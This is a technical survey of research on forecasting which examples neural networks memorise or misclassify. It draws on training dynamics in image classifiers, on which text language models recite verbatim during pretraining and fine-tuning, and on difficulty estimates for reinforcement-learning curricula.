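To check a forecast about a training example, one needs to know how often networks classify it correctly when they haven't trained on it. Feldman and Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that retraining networks without each of 50,000 examples in turn would take millions of training runs. They instead trained 4,000 ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the examples. Each image was therefore in the training sets of about 2,800 networks and missing from the other 1,200. If all 2,800 classify an image correctly but only 300 of the 1,200 do, its memorisation score is the difference between the two rates, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

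By this measure, networks memorise many of their training examples. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training examples scored above 0.25, and about 32% of ImageNet examples scored at least 0.3.

The C-score of Jiang and colleagues measures how accurately networks classify an example they weren't trained on, averaged over training sets of different sizes. More training data doesn't always improve this accuracy. For the lowest-ranked examples in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it stayed low even when networks trained on 90% of the data, and was sometimes below chance. A larger training set also strengthens the common patterns that pull the prediction away from an unusual example's label.

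### Learning speed and held-out accuracy

Jiang and colleagues compared the C-scores of CIFAR-10 examples with the training record of a ResNet-18 over 200 epochs. Confidence, averaged from the start of training to the current epoch, matched the C-scores best, with a rank correlation that reached about 0.9. This is impressive because the ResNet-18 had trained on each example, while the example's C-score came from networks that had not and that used a different architecture, Inception. C-scores from different architectures had correlations above 0.91 with one another, so 0.9 is close to the best to be expected.

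However, 0.9 is the peak over the whole run, so it doesn't show that five epochs would do as well. Forgetting counts had a slightly lower peak and took more epochs to reach it, probably because a network can't forget an example before learning it. Early differences between examples also depend on the optimiser. With stochastic gradient descent and a high initial learning rate, the network at first barely learned the examples with the lowest C-scores. With Adam, it learned examples with high and low C-scores at more similar speeds, which leaves smaller differences for an early score to detect.

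Entropy and the highest probability given to any class, whether or not it was the assigned one, both did only slightly worse than confidence. This is encouraging for new inputs, which usually have no label. But Paul and colleagues found that label-free scores at epoch 20 were no better than random choice for choosing which examples to prune. The results don't conflict, because the first concerns averages over many epochs, while the second concerns single checkpoints and a different goal.

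Learning speed also depends on how common an example is. Jiang and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 into groups by C-score, kept about 400 examples from each group and trained again. The group with the lowest C-scores passed 30% accuracy near epoch 50, compared with less than 20% at the same epoch when training on the full dataset. The group with the highest scores learned more slowly than before.

### Does EL2N track memorisation?

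Researchers seem to disagree about whether EL2N correlates with memorisation. Paul and colleagues wrote that memorisation values do not correlate with EL2N or their other scores. Horoi and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.78 between EL2N and memorisation in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*.

The 0.78 comes from *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher and colleagues, 2022), which compared eight difficulty scores on ImageNet, mostly to see which worked best for pruning. Sorscher and colleagues report correlations above 0.7 among EL2N, memorisation and a third score, so 0.78 is presumably one entry in their correlation matrix. Paul and colleagues used CIFAR-100, with EL2N from a ResNet-50 at epoch 20. Sorscher and colleagues also used ResNet-50 for their ImageNet models, so the type of network is unlikely to explain the difference.

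The choice of examples probably matters more. Paul and colleagues compared the scores on 1,015 examples supplied by Feldman and Zhang, who also report 1,015 "high-influence pairs" in CIFAR-100. Each pair consists of a training photograph with a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and a test photograph that networks classify better when they have trained on its partner. The matching number suggests that these are the same examples. If so, the comparison covered only about 2% of CIFAR-100 and left out all the photographs that networks easily get right without training on them.

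A strong correlation across a whole dataset is compatible with none among the memorised examples. A score that separates an easier half from a harder one, but orders each half at random, already has a rank correlation of 0.75 with the perfect ranking. If the hard group is a share $p$ of the dataset instead of half, the correlation is

$$3p(1-p)$$

For the 32% of ImageNet with high memorisation, the correlation is 3 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.65. If the score also puts the easier 68% in perfect order, the correlation rises to $1 - p^3$, or 0.97. In both cases, the score gives no information about which memorised examples are harder.

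So both findings could be correct, because EL2N may be good at separating memorised examples from the rest but poor at ranking the memorised ones. Feldman and Zhang published their memorisation scores for both datasets, so one could check this by computing the correlation for all of CIFAR-100 and then for the memorised examples alone. The pairs are also unusual because each training photograph needed a similar one in the test set.

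The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.9 for confidence, but Jiang and colleagues have further evidence in that case. When they grouped examples by C-score, the model learned lower-scoring groups more slowly across the whole range of scores. Learning speed therefore carries some information about the ranking of hard examples, at least for groups.

The 0.78 is also weak evidence about early training, because neither paper links it to an epoch. Sorscher and colleagues found that the epoch matters on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Heavy pruning hit a limit with EL2N scores from epoch 4 but not with scores from epoch 40.

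### Test errors that depend on one training example

The high-influence pairs also help with the question of whether a network will fail on new photographs that resemble a hard training example. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$ as

$$\text{infl}(i, j) = P(j \text{ correct} \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(j \text{ correct} \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

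The 1,015 selected pairs each consisted of a training photograph and a test photograph from the same class, where the training photograph had an influence of at least 0.15 on the test photograph. The pairs contained 888 different test photographs, or nearly 9% of the test set. For 774 of these, only one training photograph had an influence that large.

Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training photographs in these pairs and trained 100 new networks. Accuracy on the 888 test photographs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 points, and nearly all of that drop came from those 888 photographs.

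Whether the network classifies these test photographs correctly often depends on whether it has memorised one particular similar training photograph. Networks memorise hard examples mostly late in training, so they presumably get many of these test photographs right only late. A forecast made early in training would then wrongly predict errors on them. However, many of the training and test pairs with the highest influence are near-duplicates, which are unusually common in CIFAR-100.

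### Recording training dynamics for new inputs

Forecasting from a similar training example is indirect. Researchers can instead save a checkpoint after each epoch, run the new input through every checkpoint and store the predicted probabilities. This records how the network's predictions for that input change over training, without affecting training, because the input never contributes to a gradient.

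If the new inputs have labels, one can compute their confidence and variability as for training examples and draw a data map of them. On a training-set map, an example with a wrong or surprising label often leaves the hard-to-learn region once the network memorises it. The network can't memorise held-out examples, so they leave that region only if what it learns from other examples helps. A held-out map therefore shows more directly what the network fails to generalise to. But one can also use the labels to count the final errors, so the map is mainly useful for distinguishing examples the network consistently got wrong from those whose predictions kept changing.

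Even without labels, we can check whether earlier checkpoints agree with the final network. *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) uses this agreement for selective prediction, where a model declines to answer inputs it is likely to get wrong. For an input $x$, let $f_t(x)$ be the class predicted by checkpoint $t$ and $f_T(x)$ the class predicted by the final network. The disagreement $a_t$ is 0 if the two match and 1 otherwise.

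Their simplest method finds the last checkpoint whose answer differs from the final one. Suppose the answers for a photograph over ten checkpoints are "cat", "cat" and then "dog" eight times. The last different answer comes early, at checkpoint 2, so the model answers "dog". If the answer for a second photograph switches from "cat" to "dog" only at checkpoint 10, the last different answer is at checkpoint 9, and the model declines to answer. The method relies on the idea that a network's answers to inputs it has effectively learned should settle in the same way as its answers to training examples. A single late switch may be noise, so the better version averages over all the answers that differ from the final one and gives late ones more weight.

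The table shows coverage, the percentage of test inputs that the model answers, when the error rate on answered inputs is held close to a target. The first comparison method uses the final network's highest class probability. The second, self-adaptive training, builds earlier predictions into the loss function and so requires a different training procedure.

| Dataset | Target error | Checkpoint disagreement | Final probability | Self-adaptive training |
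|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 91.2 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 86.4 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 75.9 | 71.2 | 76.0 |
| SVHN | 2% | 98.5 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| SVHN | 1% | 96.3 | 93.5 | 95.7 |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 88.1 | 70.0 | 87.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 2% | 97.7 | 95.1 | 98.2 |
| Cats and dogs | 1% | 93.1 | 86.9 | 93.6 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.5% | 85.7 | 68.4 | 86.0 |

The training record clearly improves error prediction over the final network's probabilities alone, especially at low error rates. It does about as well as self-adaptive training, and it works on any network with saved checkpoints.

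The model would probably have correctly classified most of the inputs it declines. Suppose a network gets 5% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs wrong, or 500. At 86.4% coverage and 1% error, it answers 8,640 photographs and gets about 86 of them wrong. The other 414 errors are among the 1,360 photographs it declines, so it would have gotten about 30% of those wrong, six times the overall rate.

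This is good evidence that training dynamics help identify errors on unseen inputs, but it isn't evidence that early signals do. The method needs the final answer, and it gives most weight to disagreement late in training because networks often change their answers early on, even for inputs they end up getting right.

### Right in mid-training, wrong at the end

Early forecasts also miss some failures because the network gets the input right for a while. Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, measured how often this happens. Their forget fraction $F_e$ is the share of the test set that the network gets right at epoch $e$ but wrong at the end of training, epoch $E$. The share that goes from wrong to right is $L_e$. Final accuracy is then

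$$\text{acc}(E) = \text{acc}(e) + L_e - F_e$$

Test accuracy can therefore rise throughout training while the network loses some of its correct answers. Suppose accuracy is 70% at epoch $e$ and 78% at the end, with $L_e$ = 11% and $F_e$ = 3%. Predicting that every error at epoch $e$ will last would flag 30% of the test set. The network later corrects 11 of those 30 percentage points, so 19/30, or 63%, of the flagged examples are final errors. Final errors make up 22% of the test set, so the flagged examples include 19/22, or 86%, of them. The remaining final errors, 3% of the test set, were not flagged because the network classified them correctly at epoch $e$.

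Stern and Weinshall trained convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-100, TinyImagenet (a smaller version of ImageNet) and ImageNet. All the networks forgot some test examples, even when test accuracy never fell. On ImageNet, bigger versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had a larger forget fraction. The fraction was also much larger for a ResNet-18 trained on 10% of CIFAR-100 than for one trained on more of the data.

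Random fluctuation near a class boundary could explain some of these changes, but the networks had classified many of the forgotten examples correctly for a large part of training. They also classified many examples correctly for the last time within the same short span of epochs, which suggests that they forgot whole groups of similar inputs together.

Some correct answers that a network loses during training can be recovered. Stern and Weinshall averaged the final network's probabilities with those of selected checkpoints from the middle of training, giving the final network more weight. In one comparison, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on TinyImagenet from 64.95% to 66.98%, and that of a vision transformer on ImageNet from 79.16% to 79.93%. On CIFAR-100 the gain was only about a quarter of a percentage point, no larger than the variation between runs. These gains show that earlier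 checkpoints contain useful information about the final network's errors, but choosing the checkpoints and their weights requires a labelled validation set and a finished training run.

### Images that every network gets right or wrong

A forecast of a model's errors can look accurate simply because many inputs are easy or hard for every network. To measure how common such inputs are, Meding and colleagues trained 13 variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 90 epochs in *Trivial or impossible*, changing one design or training choice at a time. They then tested the networks on 50,000 validation images that had not been used for training. All 13 networks got the same 48.2% of these images right and the same 14.3% wrong. They split on the remaining 37.5%.

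People can guess fairly well which images are very easy or very hard for networks, even without a training record. Meding and colleagues showed people one image that all the networks got right and one that they all got wrong, and people picked the one that was easier for networks about 81% of the time, even without experience in machine learning. Any score based on early training should at least beat that. Wrong labels explain only a small part of the images that every network gets wrong.

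The contested images contain more than half of the errors. Networks in the study had an average accuracy of 69.05%, so the average error rate was 30.95%. Images that every network gets wrong account for 14.3 points of this. The other 16.65 points come from the contested 37.5% of images, which gives an error rate of 16.65/37.5, or about 44%, on those images. Someone who knew only which images all 13 networks get right and which they all get wrong could predict errors on the contested images little better than chance.

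To measure agreement between two networks, Meding and colleagues used error consistency. It compares $p_o$, the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, with $p_e$, the share expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For two networks with 69% accuracy, $p_e$ is 0.69² + 0.31² = 0.57. The consistency between networks was about 0.7, so a pair was both right or both wrong on about 87% of the images. When Meding and colleagues removed the images on which all the networks agreed, consistency was much lower and in many cases close to zero.

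Changing the architecture lowered consistency barely more than letting the graphics card introduce small random differences into the calculations. Errors on contested images therefore seem to depend largely on randomness in the individual run. A score averaged over ten other runs can't capture that randomness. The early record of the same run might, but only if the outcome is already partly determined by then. Meding and colleagues saved every network's answer to every image after each epoch, so one could test this by using the answers from epoch 5 to predict later errors and scoring the predictions on the contested images alone.

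The size of the contested group depends on which networks one compares. Adding networks can only shrink the unanimous groups. In a second comparison, Meding and colleagues used 11 very different models, including vision transformers and CLIP. Allowing for one exception among the models, they counted 46.0% of the images as easy and 11.5% as impossible, which left 42.5% contested.

### Forecasting the accuracy of a whole run

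Predicting how many errors a network will make is much easier than predicting which ones. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) predicted the number of errors for 23,788 short training runs on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing photographs. They used three types of network and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the penalty on large parameters and the use of batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values.

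A set of decision trees predicted each run's final test accuracy from its settings and measurements from the first five epochs. The measurements were the average loss and training accuracy after each epoch, how consistent the gradients were, and how fast the parameters grew. On settings held out for testing, the predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variance in final accuracy, depending on the dataset and network. Predictions after a single epoch were already useful.

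These figures describe differences between runs, and the runs varied widely. Some had settings so poor that training failed, and Naik and colleagues deliberately sampled many runs near the border between success and failure. If final accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, predictions that explained 92% of the variance would still have a typical error of $20\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 5.7 points. Each run lasted only 15 epochs, so the first five were a third of training.

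These measurements don't show which individual photographs a network will get wrong. Average loss can be the same whether the network does badly on trucks and well on birds or the other way round. Two runs can both end with 90% accuracy but misclassify entirely different photographs, and a perfect forecast of accuracy would be the same for both.

A forecast of overall accuracy could still help decide how many examples to flag from a ranking by difficulty. If the first five epochs suggest that a network will end with 90% accuracy on new data, one would flag the hardest tenth of the inputs instead of an arbitrary third. The ranking would have to come from measurements on each input.

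## Language models trained for few epochs or by reinforcement learning

Large language models make close to a single pass over their pretraining text. Most sequences appear in only one or a few updates, so researchers can't count forgetting events or average a probability over 200 epochs. Instead, they test checkpoints saved within the epoch or use the loss record from a smaller model. In reinforcement learning, they have the model attempt the same problem several times and count the successes.

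### Which text a model will recite

For pretraining, most forecasts about single examples predict which text the finished model will recite word for word, since that text may be private or under copyright. In this research, a sequence counts as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), produces the next 32 exactly. The test doesn't compare models trained with and without the sequence, so it can also count stock phrases that a model would produce without having seen that sequence.

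In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a family of models all trained on the same text in the same order. They used the sequences that a smaller or partly trained model had memorised to predict which ones the finished model with 12 billion parameters (12B) would memorise. The compute column is a rough estimate from model size and amount of text.

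| Forecast from | Compute, relative to the full 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B model after 23 of 146 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B model after 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B model after 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

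If an early checkpoint can reproduce a sequence, the finished model almost always can too. But a forecast made after 16% of training misses half of the sequences the model will memorise, and those are the cases that matter to someone who wants to keep the model from memorising a private email. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of a coding error. *Position*, which has the same first author, still says that checkpoints forecast memorisation better than smaller finished models do. The corrected figures support this only for late checkpoints.

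A checkpoint also can't show whether the model will memorise text it hasn't yet reached, so the checkpoint rows cover only the first 23 million sequences. Biderman and colleagues suggested moving sensitive text to the start of training, assuming that position doesn't affect memorisation. According to *Position*, later work found that models are more likely to memorise text from late in training and gradually forget earlier text unless they see it again. If so, moving a sequence to the start would affect whether the model memorises it, which is the outcome one wants to predict.

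Exact recitation is a crude early signal because one wrong token in 32 counts as a failure. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) instead measured the loss on 128 sequences. The finished model had memorised half of them, and each half contained equal numbers of frequent and rare sequences. In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, the memorised sequences had a lower average loss than the others by step 256 if they were frequent and by step 1,000 if they were rare, both within the first 1% of training.

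They also split the effect of each update on a sequence's loss into three factors:

$$\text{change in loss} = -\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \, \cos(\Phi, u)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged over the step, and $u$ is the part of the update that comes from one source, such as the sequence itself or the rest of the batch. For updates from the sequence itself, the cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised sequences, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for the others. Updates from other text tended to undo the learning of the frequent sequences but hardly affected the rare ones, which may explain why models memorise some sequences only after many repetitions.

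A simple classifier then predicted from a single checkpoint which sequences the finished model would memorise. Its accuracy was 67–69% up to step 256, compared with 50% for guessing. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, it reached 84.4% with the loss alone and 90.6% with the other factors added. For the 6.9B model, the corresponding figures were 77.3% and 88.3%.

These accuracies would mean low precision on a whole corpus. Suppose the model memorises 1% of all sequences, and the classifier is right about 90% of both groups. It would flag 0.9% of the corpus correctly and 9.9% wrongly, for a precision of about 8%. Rare sequences occur at most five times in the training text, so the model has probably not trained on them by step 1,000. Their lower loss, the earliest signal, must therefore come mostly from their resemblance to other text rather than from memory.

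Which sequences count as memorised also varies a little. Eichin and colleagues couldn't get the models to reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that Biderman and colleagues had recorded as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. In June 2026, *Position* still listed predicting which specific sequences a model will memorise as an open problem, and a test on 128 sequences doesn't settle it.

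### A forecast before fine-tuning starts

Fine-tuning is easier to study, because the datasets are smaller and researchers can afford to repeat the run. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million sequences and recorded which ones they could then recite, leaving out any that the models could recite beforehand. (The test here used 50 tokens to produce the next 50.) From this run they trained a classifier that uses only measurements on the model before fine-tuning. These include how well the text compresses, its loss, the length of its gradient, and the result of one trial step:

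$$\Delta L(x) = L(\theta; x) - L\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta; x);\, x\big)$$

This is the drop in the loss on sequence $x$ after a single update on $x$ alone, in effect a one-step training record. The researchers then undo the update.

They tested the classifier on a second million sequences from the same source and a new fine-tuning run. For Pythia-1.4B, the last three columns give the percentage of all memorised sequences that the classifier placed in the top 1%, 5% and 10% of its ranking.

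| Source | Memorised in the first run | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.015% | 94.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 97.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| OpenWebMath | 0.31% | 73.5 | 87.6 | 92.1 |
| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 32.8 | 69.0 | 75.3 |
| WildChat (conversations) | 4.09% | 7.2 | 23.1 | 37.5 |

The sources differ partly because the model memorises a different share of each. If it memorises 4% of a source's sequences, the classifier's top-ranked 1% can contain at most a quarter of them. On FineWeb, the classifier finds nearly all the memorised sequences, but most of the sequences it flags were not memorised. Even in the top 0.1%, only about 6% were.

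The trial step helps on most sources. On code, mathematics, web pages and books, 39–78% of the memorised sequences had a loss drop in the top quarter for their starting loss. On WildChat the share was 25–28%, roughly the 25% expected by chance. Sequences whose loss drops fast are more likely to be memorised here, whereas image networks memorise mainly the examples they find hard. The two findings concern different kinds of memorisation, since a language model can recite only text to which it gives a high probability.

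Borkar and colleagues also removed the top tenth of the ranking and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again. On The Stack, memorisation fell from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random tenth left it at 3.65%. Some drop was expected, because a model is unlikely to reproduce text it never trained on. The drop was surprisingly small, given that the top tenth had contained 86% of the memorised sequences in the second sample. The model may have memorised other sequences in their place, or the two samples may differ.

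Model size limits these forecasts as it does in pretraining. The 14B Qwen model memorised 93–95% of what the 0.5B model did, and much more. Based on the growth rates that Borkar and colleagues fitted, a list of the sequences the small model memorised would contain about a quarter of those the large model memorised on code and conversations, but only about 6% on web pages. A classifier trained on the small model's results did better than the list alone, with AUCs for the 14B model of 0.965 on FineWeb, 0.909 on The Stack and 0.734 on WildChat.

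### Loss records from a smaller model

Fine-tuning for several epochs again produces a short training record, but collecting it from a large model takes as much compute as the training it is meant to improve. *SmallToLarge (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) collected it from a model with 70 million parameters, much as FTFT does with data maps. It recorded the loss of each example at intervals during fine-tuning on MathInstruct, a set of 262,040 mathematics questions with solutions. It then grouped examples with similar loss curves and drew about equally from every group. Larger models fine-tuned on 11% of the data, chosen this way, matched models fine-tuned on all of it.

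Examples that had similar loss curves in the 70M model also had curves similar to one another in a 2.8B model, but those curves could differ from the ones in the small model. An example whose loss stays high in the small model may be easy for the large one. Yang and colleagues prove that examples with similar curves in the small model have similar gradients in the large one, but the proof assumes that each example's curve is similar in both models. Anyone who wants to forecast the large model's errors would have to test that assumption first.

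*Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) reports that difficulty itself transfers between model sizes. A 350M model picked hard examples for a 13B model, which then performed at least as well as one trained on all the data. This result again measures the value of the data and does not show which examples the large model gets wrong. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) trained models with 80 and 760 million parameters on several data mixtures and found an almost linear relation between their losses on whole datasets. As with forecasts of a run's accuracy, a close match in totals may not hold for single examples.

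The scores that work on images don't always work on pretraining text either. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which Marion and colleagues compared three ways to select this text. Keeping text of middling perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) worked better than selecting by EL2N or by memorisation, and sometimes better than using all the text.

### Accuracy before the model copies

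In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn to solve mathematics problems from written solutions. Each problem has one correct answer but many valid ways to reach it, which let them distinguish solving a problem from copying its written solution.

After epoch $m$, they sample several solutions to training problem $x$ and let $\text{acc}_m(x)$ be the share with the correct final answer. They also compute the perplexity of the solution given in the training set, $\text{perp}_m(x)$. If it is at or below a threshold $p$, the model has memorised that solution, and the accuracy no longer counts:

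$$\text{masked}_m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{acc}_m(x) & \text{if } \text{perp}_m(x) > p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pre-memorisation train accuracy is the best masked accuracy so far, or the current accuracy if that is lower:

$$\text{PreMem}_m(x) = \min\Big\{ \max_{m' \le m} \text{masked}_{m'}(x),\ \text{acc}_m(x) \Big\}$$

Suppose a problem's accuracy over four epochs is 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, the perplexity of its given solution is 1.8, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.02, and the threshold is 1.2. The last two epochs don't count because their perplexity is below the threshold, so the score is 0.6. If a second problem's accuracy stayed at zero until the model copied the solution, it would also end with perfect training accuracy but would score 0.

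Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two open models from 2024, on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and the number of epochs, mostly between one and six. Some runs reached nearly perfect training accuracy and still differed widely on the test set. The average pre-memorisation accuracy followed test accuracy much more closely, with these values of $R^2$, the share of variance explained:

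| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The two accuracies were also nearly equal, as expected if a model's answer for an example depends mostly on other examples until the model fits that example's own label. Image models seem to behave this way.

Kang and colleagues compared the score after epoch $m$ with test accuracy after the same epoch, so they didn't predict a later epoch from an earlier one. They also chose the threshold that gave the best match with test accuracy. One to three runs were enough to set the threshold for new runs on the same model and dataset, but those runs need labelled test problems and a fair spread of test accuracies. The match is between averages over all the problems.

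The evidence on single examples comes from a different test, in which Kang and colleagues trained the model for six epochs and then made it begin its solution to a training problem with "First" or "We know that", words the given solution didn't begin with. Accuracy had been almost perfect without these words, but with them it fell far more on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy than on those with high pre-memorisation accuracy. Pre-memorisation accuracy therefore helps identify problems for which the model has learned little more than to repeat the given solution. However, the test compared groups of problems, all from the training set.

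Kang and colleagues needed about half as much data on GSM8K, and about two thirds as much on the easier levels of MATH, when they modelled new training problems on the low-scoring ones instead of choosing them at random.

### Difficulty as a success rate

Reinforcement learning removes the written solution. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, define the difficulty of problem $x$ at step $t$ as

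$$d_t(x) = 1 - p_t(x)$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the current model's probability of success. In practice one estimates it from $G$ attempts. If the true rate is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.18 with eight attempts and 0.09 with 32.

Difficulty also determines how much the model can learn from a problem. In GRPO, a common training method, each attempt has a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and its weight in the update depends on the average reward $\bar r$ of its group:

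$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sqrt{\bar r (1 - \bar r)}}$$

With one success in eight attempts, the successful attempt has a weight of 2.65. With seven successes, each has a weight of 0.38. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include a success.

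In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted a 1.5B model's attempts into five difficulty levels at steps 0 and 240 of GRPO training on MATH. By step 240, updates on easy questions had shrunk to almost nothing, while on hard ones the model had improved slowly and still made many errors. Two snapshots can't show when individual questions changed, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that learning can differ greatly between problems in the same difficulty group.

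An early success rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Success spread steadily from easy problems to hard ones when the training set contained every step from short to long numbers. With only a few widely spaced lengths, the models failed on the long numbers for extended periods, and then accuracy either jumped or stayed flat. Whether a model later solves a problem it fails early in training can therefore depend on which other problems are in the training set.

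### Fixed and re-estimated orderings

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for one pass over GSM8K and tested 1,495 of the training problems at 14 points in the run, with 32 attempts per problem each time. The average success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. The rank correlation between the problems' first and last success rates was 0.81, so their order of difficulty changed fairly little.

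Of the 270 problems that began with a medium success rate (0.375 to 0.625), only 56 (21%) were still in that range at the end. Noise explains some of this change, but most of it is probably real, because a rough calculation suggests that about two thirds of the problems would stay in the range if the same model were measured twice.

Their evidence that difficulty goes up and down is weaker. Over half of the problems changed direction at least once if changes in success rate of 0.125 or more count. But for a medium-difficulty problem, 0.125 is about one standard error of the difference between two measurements. With a minimum change of 0.25, only 5% of the problems changed direction.

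Li and colleagues tested whether outdated estimates harm training by comparing several ways to choose problems. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs. For the first three methods, the average uses the highest accuracy reached at any point in each run, which slightly overstates their performance.

| Problems used for training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, in no particular order | 64.4% |
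| All, from easy to hard by success rate before training | 65.2% |
| Only those of medium difficulty, re-estimated during training | 64.5% |
| From easy to moderately hard, re-estimated during training | 65.9% |
| The same, after moving on to harder problems | 64.1% |

The fixed ordering went out of date during training. The 500 problems due next at step 5,500 had an average success rate of 0.40 before training and 0.56 by that step. The fixed ordering still beat a method that re-estimated difficulty and always chose medium problems. The best re-estimated schedule beat the fixed one by 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 points in the three runs, or about 3, 5 and 19 test questions. The two schedules also differed in which problems they used at each stage, so re-estimation may not account for the whole lead.

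Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap on MATH. GRPO averaged 39.1% over seven benchmarks, and a fixed progression through the dataset's five difficulty levels averaged 39.3%. Their method, which gives more weight to questions that are currently of medium difficulty for the model, averaged 41.3%. The fixed levels come with the dataset and don't reflect which questions were hard for this model at the start, so the result provides little evidence about early estimates. The method also favours questions on which the model gives its own attempts a high probability, and it repeats the most useful questions. This repetition accounted for more than half of the gain on three of the benchmarks.

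A stable order and unstable groups are compatible. In item response theory, a method from psychological testing, the simplest model gives the probability of success on problem $i$ as

$$p_i(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_t - b_i)}}$$

where $a_t$ is the model's ability at step $t$ and $b_i$ is the fixed hardness of the problem. Suppose two problems start with success rates of 0.50 and 0.30. If ability rises by 1, the rates become 0.73 and 0.54. The first problem has left the medium range and the second has entered it, but their order is the same. If training worked exactly like this, a ranking from the start would stay valid throughout, and a few attempts on some of the problems would be enough to bring all the success rates up to date.

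Recent methods rely on something similar. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (August 2026) predicts the model's current success rate on a problem from past attempts at related problems. *FADE* (November 2026) keeps each problem's difficulty fixed while tracking several skills that change quickly. With several skills, the difficulty order of problems can also change, for example when a model improves at algebra sooner than at geometry.

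The difficulty of problems that the model has never solved remains hard to estimate. Zero successes in 32 attempts is compatible with any success rate up to about 9%. At 9%, about half of all groups of eight attempts would contain a success for the model to learn from, while at 0.1% fewer than one group in a hundred would.
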